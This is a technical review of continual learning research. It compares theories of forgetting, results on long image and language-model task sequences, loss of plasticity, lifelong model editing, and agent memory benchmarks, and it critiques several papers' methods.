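In the two-task model, moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting after one pass. Two papers have simpler results that seem to contradict each other. According to *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026), a larger difference between tasks never lowers the paper's bound on forgetting. In *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, Li, Ding and Hu (2026) conclude that similar later tasks increase forgetting, while unrelated ones contribute very little. Much of the disagreement comes from the papers' different definitions of similarity and forgetting.

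Cao and colleagues study a learner that makes one pass over each task's data and trains on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Each task i has a set of best weights, w_i*, and two tasks are similar if their best weights are close. Forgetting is how much the squared distance between the learner's weights and w_i* has grown since it finished task i, averaged over tasks.

In the linear regression model, one w* solves every task, so this difference can be zero at any angle between the inputs. That model describes tasks with different inputs but compatible answers, whereas Cao and colleagues allow the answers to conflict. The two definitions of forgetting can give opposite results. In the two-task example at 45 degrees, learning task two halves the squared distance to w*, from m² to m²/2, which is an improvement by that measure, but it raises the loss on task one from zero to m²/4.

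Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bound can't capture cases where forgetting first rises and then falls as tasks become less similar.

Li, Ding and Hu study a model with frozen weights that reads examples of several tasks in one prompt. Each task has its own rule for turning inputs into outputs. They measure forgetting as the mean squared change in the model's prediction for a task between the end of that task and the end of the prompt. They analyse a simplified attention layer without softmax, which gives all earlier examples equal weight. With many examples per task, its predictions follow the average of the rules for all the tasks it has read so far.

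After two tasks, the rule behind the prediction for task one has changed from w_1 to (w_1 + w_2)/2. If both rules have length 1 and the angle between them is φ, and the input features are independent with variance 1, forgetting is

‖w_2 − w_1‖²/4 = sin²(φ/2)

This is zero for identical rules, 0.5 for orthogonal ones and 1 for opposite ones. So in the formula, more similar tasks cause less forgetting, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. That conclusion seems to result from a missed minus sign. In the full formula, the terms that link an earlier task to a later one are negative when the two are similar, so they reduce the total. Similarity does increase forgetting when the later tasks resemble each other but not the earlier one, because their effects add up.

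The formula also predicts that, if all T rules are orthogonal, forgetting of the first task grows with length as (T − 1)/T, which is 0.5 after two tasks, 0.95 after 20 and 0.998 after 600. The first task's examples are still in the prompt, but their share of the average shrinks with each new task.

With the sign corrected, both 2026 theories predict more forgetting when answers conflict. The linear regression model describes a different source of forgetting, which remains even when all the answers are compatible.

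### Tests on networks

The two-task prediction has some support. Evron and colleagues cite experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues in which large networks forgot little when two tasks were very similar or very different.

The projection model also suggests that consecutive tasks should differ, because each step then removes more of the error. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, using 50 two-class problems made from CIFAR-100. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a pre-trained network, with a penalty for changing the weights. Always choosing the remaining task the classifier fitted worst gave higher average accuracy than a random order.

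This strategy can fail when each task comes only once. Tsipory and colleagues also constructed collections of tasks for which it then leaves a loss of about one eighth of the maximum, however long the sequence. When tasks may repeat, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/3). They left class-incremental learning to future work.

Cao and colleagues trained small networks on six tasks in a row. As expected, less similar tasks caused more forgetting. Average backward transfer on MNIST was +0.6 points when one task's pixels were in the same order as the first task's, and −5.5 when they were completely reshuffled. Increasing the data from 1,500 to 5,000 examples per task lowered final accuracy from 72.5% to 57.9%, which fits the part of their bound that grows with the number of updates.

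Their test of task order is less convincing. Networks forgot slightly less when two similar tasks were next to each other than when they were far apart. But the bound favours keeping similar tasks together under some conditions and apart under others, and it is unclear which conditions apply to a network, so either result would have agreed with the theory.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts with examples of sentiment classification followed by examples of news topic classification. With one example per task, accuracy on sentiment fell from 93.4% to 47.2% after the news example. With 19 examples per task, it fell from 92.2% to 53.6%. Both final accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two sentiment labels. The two tasks are largely unrelated, so the result fits the averaging formula better than the paper's claim that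 unrelated tasks do little harm. The evidence for averaging is weak, though, because the model may have started to answer with news topics. Averaging also predicts a gradual decline, whereas the Transformer that read streams longer than its practice streams failed suddenly.

The longest of these network experiments has 50 tasks, so the predicted rates remain untested on sequences of hundreds of tasks. Levinstein and colleagues also left testing their increasing penalty on standard benchmarks to future work. Testing the 1/k rate directly would require hundreds of tasks that can all be solved by one set of weights, presented in random order, and measurements of the mean loss on past tasks as well as accuracy.

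## Hundreds of tasks with harder images

The best networks in the 600-character tests had already been trained on hundreds of similar characters. Photographs differ in lighting, background and viewpoint as well as shape, so a learner may have to change more of its network to recognise them. Long tests on richer images mostly confirm that plain networks and penalty methods forget nearly everything. They also show that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn, a separate fault that short tests miss.

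### From characters to photographs

*Continual learning under domain transfer with sparse synaptic bursting* (Beaulieu, Clune and Cheney, 2021) tested TSAR, a successor to ANML, on images quite different from the ones it had practised on. ANML's gate scales each feature of the prediction network, whereas TSAR uses a second network to produce a number between 0 and 1 for every weight of the classifier. A number near 0 nearly removes the weight's effect and nearly stops it from changing.

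TSAR was meta-trained on 963 Omniglot characters with the OML procedure. It then learned 100 ImageNet classes one after another, from 30 photographs of each, with one update per photograph and no frozen layers. The table shows how many of the 3,000 training photographs each learner labelled correctly at the end.

| Learner | Training re-test after 100 classes |
|---|---|
| TSAR, weights almost silent before meta-training | 92.2% |
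| TSAR, weights at half strength before meta-training | 57.5% |
| OML | 13.9% |
| TSAR's classifier, meta-trained without the second network | 1.5% |
| TSAR's classifier, not meta-trained | 1.0% |

A learner that remembered only the latest class would score 1%. TSAR scored far higher, and it did similarly well on classes from CIFAR-100. Its accuracy fell only modestly when it practised on 25 characters instead of 963.

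TSAR's 92.2% is its accuracy when re-tested on its training photographs, so it does not show that TSAR can recognise new ones. In Frati and colleagues' experiment, which also had 30 photographs per class, even shuffled training gave only 33% to 38% on new photographs of 20 classes. TSAR's accuracy on new photographs of 100 classes would probably be far below its re-test score. OML's low score is also hard to interpret. If its convolutional layers stayed frozen, as in the original design, its features were made for handwriting, and it may never have learned many of the photographs.

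TSAR used largely the same weights for every class, in short bursts set off by particular images. While it learned a class, the positive weights leading to that class's output became more active and therefore easier to change. Over the next ten classes, the second network made these weights less active again, which protected them from change and made the old class less likely to be predicted for images of new classes.

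Freezing layers had helped ANML on Omniglot, but Beaulieu and colleagues found that accuracy on photographs dropped when they stopped updating the regulation of the convolutional layers during the sequence.

### 2,000 shapes and 71 datasets

Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Continual Learning*, avoided the shortage of classes by generating them. Their tool, Infinite dSprites, draws random closed shapes and shows each one in every combination of eight sizes, eight angles, eight horizontal positions and eight vertical positions, which makes 4,096 images per shape. Their test has 200 tasks of ten shapes each, and the learner gets no task labels at test time. After every task, they tested the network on held-out images of every shape so far. They used about 41 images per shape until the test set reached its cap of 50,000 images, after about 122 tasks. From then on they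 kept a balanced sample, which left about 25 images for each of the 2,000 shapes at the end.

Fostiropoulos, Zhu and Itti aimed for variety instead in *Batch Model Consolidation*. Their benchmark, Stream, puts 71 public image datasets in a row, with images of aircraft, skin diseases, sign-language letters and satellite views, among others. It has 2,866 classes and 6.8 million training images, and again provides no task labels at test time. To save computation, every method trains a small network on frozen features from CLIP, a large pre-trained image model. The score is an average over datasets, so a dataset with two classes counts as much as one with 365.

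Penalty methods failed on both benchmarks. On Infinite dSprites, Dziadzio and colleagues tried Synaptic Intelligence, which penalizes changes to important weights, and Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes to the network's outputs. Neither did better than plain training at any penalty strength. On Stream, elastic weight consolidation and plain training both scored 2.1%, the equivalent of one and a half datasets out of 71. Both methods also scored only 3.7% on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, so the length of the sequence is not the main reason for the low scores.

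Replay with a buffer of 20,000 images kept accuracy on Infinite dSprites high for longer, but after many tasks it too began to fall. Dziadzio and colleagues conclude that standard methods inevitably collapse and that a memory buffer only delays this. Their main replay experiment is weak evidence for forgetting, though, because accuracy would have fallen even if the network forgot nothing. The network trained only on the buffer, which held equal numbers of images of every shape, including the newest. By task 200 it had ten training images of each shape, old or new, down from 2,000.

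They also tried the more common form of replay, which mixes stored images with all the data from the current task. To their surprise, it did better, even though it favours the current task. A plausible reason is that the network could learn general features of shapes from the roughly 40,000 new images in each task.

"Collapse" is also a strong word for some of the results. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores the network's old output scores along with the images, and trains the network to reproduce them. With a buffer of only 5,000 images, or 2.5 per shape, its accuracy was still 40% after 200 tasks. That is equivalent to recognizing 800 of the 2,000 shapes, more than the network had seen before task 80. So the number of shapes it could recognize was probably still growing even as its accuracy fell.

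### Why the winning methods won

On each of the two benchmarks, the researchers' own method did much better than all the others, partly because it had easier conditions.

Dziadzio and colleagues' method stores one clean reference image of every shape. A network learns to estimate how far each input has been moved, turned and resized. The method then reverses these changes and finds the most similar reference image. Every shape is changed in the same ways, so later tasks train the network further on the same skill, and accuracy on earlier shapes rises over time. With 2,000 shapes stored, the method recognised ten entirely new shapes with 96% accuracy from one reference image each. Accuracy rose to 100% when the 2,000 old shapes were removed from the possible answers, so including them had lowered accuracy by only four points.

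However, the network learned from the true position, size and angle of every training image, while the competing methods received only class labels. The network was also given the clean reference images. Dziadzio and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that photographs seldom come with such information. When they trained a network to match images to the same reference images without the position, size and angle data, its accuracy fell as the sequence of tasks grew, though more slowly than with plain training.

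On Stream, Batch Model Consolidation (BMC) scored 70.4%, and the next best method, ordinary experience replay, scored 41.4%. BMC makes ten copies of the current model and trains each on a different dataset, with a penalty that keeps the copies' internal features close to the original's. The main model then trains on samples from all ten datasets and on its long-term memory, while learning to match the copies' features.

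The main model therefore learns 71 datasets in eight updates, with up to ten datasets mixed in each. This is sensible if ten datasets are available at once, but it makes the sequence much shorter for BMC than for the other methods. In a separate experiment with 128 tasks, accuracy rose steadily with the number of copies, which fits this explanation. BMC also had a memory of 15,000 images plus temporary buffers, compared with 10,000 for the other methods.

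Fostiropoulos and colleagues compare the 70.4% with an upper bound of 89.3%, the average accuracy of networks trained on one dataset each. Those networks never had to choose among all 2,866 classes, so the bound, unlike a shuffled control, does not include the effect of crowding. The comparison also omits order-independent classifiers, such as ridge regression with running totals, although frozen CLIP features are what such a classifier needs.

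### When rankings change

Fostiropoulos and colleagues also list results on two shorter benchmarks. DER++ is DER with an added loss on the stored labels. iCaRL stores representative images and classifies by class averages, GDumb trains only on a balanced memory, and DMC merges an old and a new network using unrelated images.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | Stream, 71 tasks |
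|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 8.5% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.1% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| Experience replay | 12.4% | 27.4% | 41.4% |
| iCaRL | 25.5% | 14.1% | 23.4% |
| DER++ | 27.0% | 39.0% | 19.4% |
| GDumb | 36.0% | not given | 33.0% |
| DMC | 36.2% | not given | 1.0% |
| BMC | 66.5% | 49.4% | 70.4% |

BMC stays at the top, and plain training and elastic weight consolidation stay near the bottom, but the order of the other methods changes a lot. DMC was the best of the older methods on CIFAR-100 and the worst on Stream. DER++ beat experience replay on both short benchmarks but had less than half of experience replay's accuracy on Stream. Fostiropoulos and colleagues also found experience replay ahead of DER++ with features from two other pre-trained networks, so this reversal is not specific to CLIP.

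They suspect that extra loss terms such as the one in DER++ carry a bias towards recent tasks into the stored data, but they say the cause needs further study. DER scored only 5.6% on Stream, but it did better than experience replay with a buffer of the same size on Infinite dSprites, which has nearly three times as many tasks. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low score. The variety of the material probably matters more, since Stream moves from aircraft to clothing to eye scans, while the shapes in Infinite dSprites are much the same from one task to the next.

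Experience replay's lead over iCaRL doesn't require a long sequence either, since it had already appeared on Tiny ImageNet with ten tasks. The results on short sequences also came from other papers and used memories of different sizes. On Stream, Fostiropoulos and colleagues ran the older methods with their published settings where they could, and those settings may suit short benchmarks better. A fair test of the effect of length would run the same methods on the first 10, 20, 40 and 71 datasets in several random orders, and tune them all the same way.

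GDumb uses only 10,000 stored images, about 3.5 per class, and still scored 33.0%. Methods such as iCaRL and DER++ scored lower, even though they had the same amount of memory and could also use all the data from each new task.

### More steps without more classes

A benchmark can have hundreds of steps but few classes. CORe50 consists of videos of 50 objects, recorded under different conditions. *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* introduced a version with 391 training batches. The first batch shows ten objects, and each later batch contains about 300 images of a single object. *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (2020) describes a contest track that used this version without task labels.

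*Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (2019) sets out three schedules:

| Batches | First batch | Each later batch |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 10 classes, about 3,000 images | 5 classes, about 1,500 images |
| 196 | 10 classes, about 3,000 images | 2 classes, about 600 images |
| 391 | 10 classes, about 3,000 images | 1 class, about 300 images |

Each schedule contains 400 recordings, or eight per object. Unusually, the three schedules differ in the number of steps while the number of classes and the amount of data stay the same. Comparing them would show the effect of learning classes one at a time instead of in groups, which the Omniglot experiments could not isolate.

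Objects return about once every 50 batches in the longest schedule, so even a forgetful learner regularly sees them again. The test set also covers all 50 objects from start to finish. A learner that has seen only the first ten can score at most 20%. As it trains on the others, its accuracy on CORe50 can rise even if it is forgetting a lot.

*NEVIS'22* (2022) describes a stream of 100 tasks in historical order, drawn from 30 years of computer vision conference papers. It samples papers at random from each year and keeps the classification tasks that have public data. The benchmark is meant to encourage systems that learn more efficiently as they gain experience, so it scores computation as well as accuracy. This rules out keeping all the data and retraining from scratch for every task, which accuracy alone would reward. Because the tasks run in historical order, though, a change in results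 over the stream could reflect the changing difficulty of the datasets as much as the learner's experience.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured how well a network learns each new task, without testing for forgetting. They made thousands of two-class tasks from ImageNet, such as telling cats from houses, with 600 training and 100 test photographs per class. They trained a network on each task for 250 passes, then tested it on that task alone before moving to the next. The results form the diagonal of the accuracy matrix. Later tasks are no harder than earlier ones, so a decline in accuracy means the network is learning new tasks less well.

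The network scored up to 88% on early tasks. After 2,000 tasks, it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

A short test could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. With small learning rates, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell. The highest of the three learning rates shown gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks, but its accuracy eventually fell below the linear network's.

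Three changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. First, more hidden units died. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every image, its gradient is also zero, so its incoming weights never change and it stays dead. In a test with 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels rearranged differently, up to a quarter of the units had died by the end. Second, the weights grew steadily larger, which tends to slow learning. Third, the remaining units became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features to build on. Dohare and colleagues call these changes partial explanations. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, worsened the decline without making any of these changes much worse. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites other explanations, including some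 based on the curvature of the loss.

Larger networks lost less plasticity in the MNIST test, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some. The popular optimiser Adam made the problem much worse. Normalising the outputs of each layer helped at first and hurt later, so whether it beat plain training also depended on when the test stopped.

Loss of plasticity probably had little to do with the Omniglot results. A complete run through 600 characters takes 9,000 updates, only as many as three two-class ImageNet tasks at 3,000 updates each. ANML also trains only its output layer in the main test, which has no hidden units that could die. The risk is greater in tests such as Infinite dSprites, where the whole network trains to convergence on 200 tasks.

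### Mistaking lost plasticity for forgetting

Suppose a learner saves a separate copy of its network after every task, so it cannot forget. Its accuracy on new tasks falls linearly from 89% on the first to 77% on the 2,000th, so its final average over all tasks is 83%. If a shuffled control scores 89%, the relative drop is 6.7%. Anyone who tests only at the end would probably call this forgetting, and might add replay or a penalty on weight changes. Neither would address the falling accuracy on new tasks, and the penalty could make it worse by restricting the network further.

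Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take interference from old outputs for a lost ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues describe a ten-task study by Chaudhry and colleagues in which networks seemed to become less able to learn new classes. Each task added outputs that competed with the old ones. When Chaudhry and colleagues removed the old outputs before each new task, most of the effect disappeared.

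In a class-incremental test, the diagonal of the accuracy matrix also falls because of crowding. To account for this, Dohare and colleagues compared the learner at each stage with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. They taught the learner, an 18-layer network, the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, and kept all the old classes in the training data so that forgetting could not affect the comparison.

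The network with earlier training did better than the new one at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate with all 100. Both networks had the same data and had to choose among the same classes, so crowding cannot explain the difference. Accuracy on a class was unrelated to when the class had arrived, so a position profile would have been flat and would not have shown the difference.

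This comparison needs all the old data, which can't be used in a test of forgetting. For a sequence of 600 characters, one could instead save copies of the learner after 0, 200, 400 and 600 characters, train each copy on the same ten new characters in shuffled order, and test it on choosing among only those ten. If the later copies did worse, the learner would have lost plasticity, since neither forgetting the old characters nor competition from their outputs could affect the score.

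### Keeping the ability to learn without losing the past

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used hidden units to random incoming weights as training goes on. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |unit's output| × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

Continual backpropagation occasionally resets the unit with the lowest utility. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect until it has learned something, and protects the unit from another reset for a set number of updates. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it reset about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates. This prevented the loss of plasticity, and the network reached 76.1% accuracy on all 100 classes. Continual backpropagation also did best on the two-class ImageNet tasks.

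A simpler remedy, penalizing large weights, was enough to keep the network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, but it only partly solved the problem on rearranged MNIST. The ordinary network in the CIFAR-100 experiment already had such a penalty and lost plasticity anyway. Adding small random changes to all the weights helped further, but the result was sensitive to the size of those changes.

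None of these tests shows whether continual backpropagation protects old knowledge when the old data are gone. It may not, because the utility estimate mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates, which would cover only seven characters in an Omniglot sequence. A unit that matters only for the first character could have a low utility estimate by the hundredth character and lose its weights. The CIFAR-100 experiment did not test this, because the old classes were still in the training data and kept the units they needed in use.

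It therefore makes sense to score the two abilities separately, as some later work does. *NeuMoSync* (2026) includes a test in which networks memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images. Continual backpropagation had a higher average final accuracy (38.2%) than CReLU (35.0%), a method that changes how hidden units respond, but CReLU had higher backward transfer (3.3 against 0.8). Combining a remedy for forgetting (elastic weight consolidation) with one for lost plasticity (a penalty that pulls weights towards their starting values) reached only 25.1%, so using both kinds of remedy does not guarantee a good result.

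*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) reports results for its method, MESU, on 200 tasks with rearranged MNIST pixels. MESU was more accurate than established methods and better at learning further tasks. But such tasks normally share the same ten digit labels, so the number of possible answers does not grow.

Some recent class-incremental methods have been tested on more than 100 steps. They include LoRanPAC, which relies on a frozen pre-trained network, and Lou and colleagues' method, which needs several classes per task. Other methods are still tested on far fewer tasks, even when they are meant to scale. *Multi-Synaptic Cooperation* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy over five to ten tasks and gives the learner task labels at test time. Its network uses parameter isolation, so a run of several hundred tasks would mainly test the network's capacity.

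## Long sequences for language models and agents

For a language model, a task is usually a whole dataset, such as film reviews to sort into positive and negative, and most published sequences stop at 15 tasks. Some sequences have hundreds or thousands of steps, but each step is smaller, such as a single fact or a level of a game. Other systems store what they learn as text without changing the model's weights, so forgetting means something different for them.

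### From five tasks to thirty

Feng, Wang and colleagues (*FOREVER*, 2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on three standard benchmarks. The shortest has five text classification tasks. Long Sequence adds ten tasks to those five, and SuperNI has 15 tasks that are more varied, including summarising and dialogue. They then shuffled Long Sequence and SuperNI together into one sequence of 30 tasks. The methods used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

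The table gives the final average score, with backward transfer in brackets. VBM and FOREVER both replay stored examples at growing intervals. VBM measures the intervals in training steps, and FOREVER measures them by how far the weights have moved.

| Method | 5 tasks | Long Sequence, 15 tasks | SuperNI, 15 tasks | Combined, 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.2 (−12.6) | 36.0 (−17.5) | 8.2 (−27.4) | not given |
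| Elastic weight consolidation | 51.0 (−10.3) | 44.8 (−13.8) | 32.9 (−18.6) | not given |
| Replay mixed into every step | 65.8 (−8.0) | 65.1 (−11.4) | 34.6 (−14.1) | not given |
| VBM | 71.5 (−5.2) | 68.1 (−6.1) | 41.3 (−3.7) | 26.7 (−12.8) |
| FOREVER | 72.9 (−4.7) | 69.4 (−5.0) | 42.1 (−2.9) | 27.9 (−10.8) |
| All tasks at once | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 | not given |

The last row serves as the shuffled control. Its results are almost the same for 5 tasks as for the 15 tasks of Long Sequence, so the longer benchmark is no harder in itself. Yet the relative drop grows from 39% to 54% for plain training and from 6% to 11% for FOREVER.

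FOREVER averaged 55.8 over the two 15-task benchmarks, but only 27.9 when the same tasks formed a single 30-task sequence. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulated forgetting, but their figures suggest that forgetting explains the smaller part of it. Adding the points lost to forgetting back to the final average gives the average score just after training on each task, which was about 59 in the two shorter sequences and 38 in the long one. That difference accounts for about 21 of the 28 points of decline.

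The three other methods that ran on all 30 tasks also scored between 37 and 39 just after training, so the problem is not specific to FOREVER. The models may have lost plasticity, or the added weights may have been too few for 30 tasks. Training a fresh copy of the model on each task would show how much of the shortfall came from the earlier tasks.

### Tasks that rehearse each other

A longer sequence can also make forgetting look milder. Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on three orders of four classification tasks and three orders of the 15 Long Sequence tasks. HiDe-LoRA, a method with both shared and task-specific added weights, lost 5.8, 6.0 and 4.2 points on earlier tasks in the short sequences, compared with 5.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in the long ones.

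They attribute this to the 15 tasks repeating a few types, so that training on later tasks partly rehearses earlier ones. Amazon, Yelp and IMDB, for example, are all review datasets, and training on one probably helps with the others. This overlap is a weaker form of the returning classes in SCoLe.

Results on a more varied benchmark support the explanation. TRACE-8 has only eight tasks, but they include summarising meetings, completing Python code and doing arithmetic. With the same model and number of examples per task, plain sequential training lost 8.0 points on TRACE-8 and only 1.5 in one of the 15-task orders. But Feng and colleagues found more forgetting with 15 tasks than with five. They used a smaller model and a fifth as many training examples per task, and it is unclear which difference matters. A sequence of 15 unrelated tasks would be a more direct test.

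TRACE-8 also shows why final scores need a baseline. Before any training on the tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.6% when its prompt contained a few worked examples. After sequential training on all eight tasks, it scored 45.7%. Unlike an Omniglot network, which can't name a new character before training on it, a language model already has many of the skills being tested, so it may reach a respectable final score without having learned anything from the sequence.

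### Editing thousands of facts

The closest counterpart to a sequence of hundreds of classes is lifelong model editing. Each edit changes a model's answer to one factual question through a small, targeted change to its weights. After thousands of edits, researchers put all the edited questions to the model again. They usually report three scores:

- Efficacy is the accuracy on the edited questions themselves, like a training re-test.
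- Generalisation is the accuracy on reworded versions, like a held-out test.
- Specificity is the accuracy on unrelated questions, which should stay the same.

The model chooses its words from the same vocabulary throughout, so crowding can't explain a decline.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, describe a method that needs no repeated optimisation. For a single edit, it works as follows:

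1. The program runs the question and the new answer through the model and records h, the list of numbers that enters a chosen layer at the position of the answer.
2. It computes a gradient, which shows how the layer's output should change to make the answer more probable.
3. It rescales both lists by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, calculated over all the edits so far.
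4. It multiplies the rescaled gradient by a negative constant and by the squared length of the rescaled h. The result, v, is the desired change in the layer's output.
5. It finds the change in the layer's weights, Δ, by ridge regression and adds it to the weights.

For one edit, the last step has a simple solution:

Δ = h vᵀ / (1 + ‖h‖²)

For another question, whose list at this layer is z, the layer's output then changes by

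(z·h) / (1 + ‖h‖²) × v

This contains the same kind of dot product as the interference between two images in OML. If h is (1, 1), the output for the edited question moves by two thirds of v. The output for a question with the list (1, 0), which shares one active number with h, moves by one third of v. If a question's list shares no active numbers with h, its output doesn't move.

In the experiments, UltraEdit made 100 edits per turn and solved for them together. It solves only for the current batch, so later edits can overwrite earlier ones. RanPAC also uses ridge regression, but its totals cover every image so far. The running statistics in UltraEdit's third step were essential. Averaged over three models, efficacy after 20,000 edits fell from 84% to 36% without the rescaling, and to 1% with rescaling but no updates to the statistics.

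The next table compares methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct using questions from ZsRE, a standard editing dataset. WISE keeps its edits in a copy of part of one layer. AlphaEdit changes weights only in directions that the knowledge to be preserved does not use, and RLEdit trains a second network to produce the weight changes.

| Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
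| None | 0 | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 20,000 | 12.2% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| WISE (2024) | 20,000 | 40.9% | 40.3% | 37.4% |
| AlphaEdit (2025) | 20,000 | 74.3% | 67.9% | 22.9% |
| RLEdit (2025) | 20,000 | 91.3% | 89.7% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit (2025) | 20,000 | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| UltraEdit (2025) | 100,000 | 87.8% | 85.5% | 46.7% |

After fine-tuning, the model answered fewer of the edited questions correctly than before any editing. With AlphaEdit, the model learned most of the edits, but its answers to unrelated questions got worse. On another model, Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit scored zero on all three measures.

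UltraEdit's efficacy declines slowly as edits accumulate on most datasets. On the researchers' own dataset, it was 85.7% after 20,000 edits and 83.5% after two million. On WikiBigEdit, which consists of real changes to the Wikidata database, it fell further, from 79.6% after 17,000 edits to 69.0% after 500,000.

### What the editing scores leave out

Specificity is meant to measure whether editing leaves unrelated answers unchanged, yet it rose in several of these tests. On the researchers' dataset, the model answered 27% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and 78% after two million edits. Results on FEVER, a set of claims labelled as supported, refuted or undecided, suggest a reason. Accuracy on the unrelated claims rose from 0.3% before editing to 67% after 20,000 edits. The initial score is far below what guessing among three labels would give, so the unedited model was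 probably not answering in the expected form.

Editing therefore seems to teach the model the answer format as well as the facts, and learning the format also raises efficacy. Comparing the edited model with one that learned the same format from other facts would remove this effect.

Teacher forcing can inflate the scores further. It gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. Suppose an answer has three words, and the model gets each right 80% of the time if the previous ones are correct. Teacher forcing scores the model at 80%, but the model would produce the whole answer unaided only 51% of the time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method's scores dropped when the model had to generate the answer unaided, and that weaker methods dropped most. Gu and colleagues also had a second language model judge the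 answers to the ZsRE questions, and UltraEdit still did well.

A model may also repeat an edited fact without being able to use it. After 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits with UltraEdit, LLaMA-3 correctly answered 79.6% of questions about the edited facts but only 35.6% of questions that required combining facts. The unedited model scored 26.4% on this second kind of question, and editing with AlphaEdit reduced that score to almost zero.

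To check whether editing had damaged other abilities, Gu and colleagues tested the edited LLaMA-3 on sentiment, broad knowledge, paraphrase and logical inference. After 20,000 edits, fine-tuning and AlphaEdit had markedly lowered its scores on all four tests. RLEdit had mainly harmed inference, and UltraEdit had caused almost no loss. Gu and colleagues did not repeat these tests after two million edits. The tests also require short answers, so they could miss damage to longer writing or reasoning.

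### One hundred kitchens

In reinforcement learning, *MEAL* avoids the shortage of tasks by generating them. Its main environment is Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and deliver soup together. Each task is a new kitchen layout, and training on one takes about two minutes on a single GPU. A score of 1 is the best one agent could achieve alone.

With two agents, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) scored 1.60 after 10 tasks, and a variant called Online EWC scored 1.55. After 100 tasks, EWC scored 0.23 and Online EWC scored 1.45. EWC adds a new penalty for every finished task, and the penalties build up until the shared weights can hardly change. Online EWC keeps one running estimate of each weight's importance and gradually discounts older tasks. EWC's score therefore fell mainly because it failed to learn new tasks, and protecting old weights more strongly would make this worse.

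The agents always knew which kitchen they were in and had a separate output layer for each. Removing the separate layers reduced scores to about a third, so even the good result at 100 tasks is weak evidence of how well learners would do without task labels.

### Agents that store experience as text

A language-model agent works on a problem in several steps, often with tools such as a database or a command line. It can learn without any change to its weights if it keeps a record of past work. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) writes this as

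S_t = U(S_{t−1}, D_t)

where S is the stored text, D_t is the new experience and U is the procedure that updates the text.

*Continual Learning Bench* tests such systems in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. Each task is a series of problems with a shared structure that the agent has to discover. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with misleading column names. If it works out the naming rules early, it needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and makes some of the agent's knowledge obsolete.

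A strong model may do well on such problems without learning anything. The benchmark therefore also runs each system without its memory and calculates

gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25% of the possible improvement. The table shows some of the results for models from early 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

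| Model | How it stores experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the prompt | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which shortens its history as it grows | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the prompt | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
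| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

The benchmark paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did beat the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 matched it with the same model. *SCLATE* (2026), which tested ten configurations on seven benchmarks, concludes more cautiously that an added memory system does not reliably beat the memory an agent already has. Over hundreds of problems, the full history could also become too long for the prompt, and the agent would have to drop or shorten some of it.

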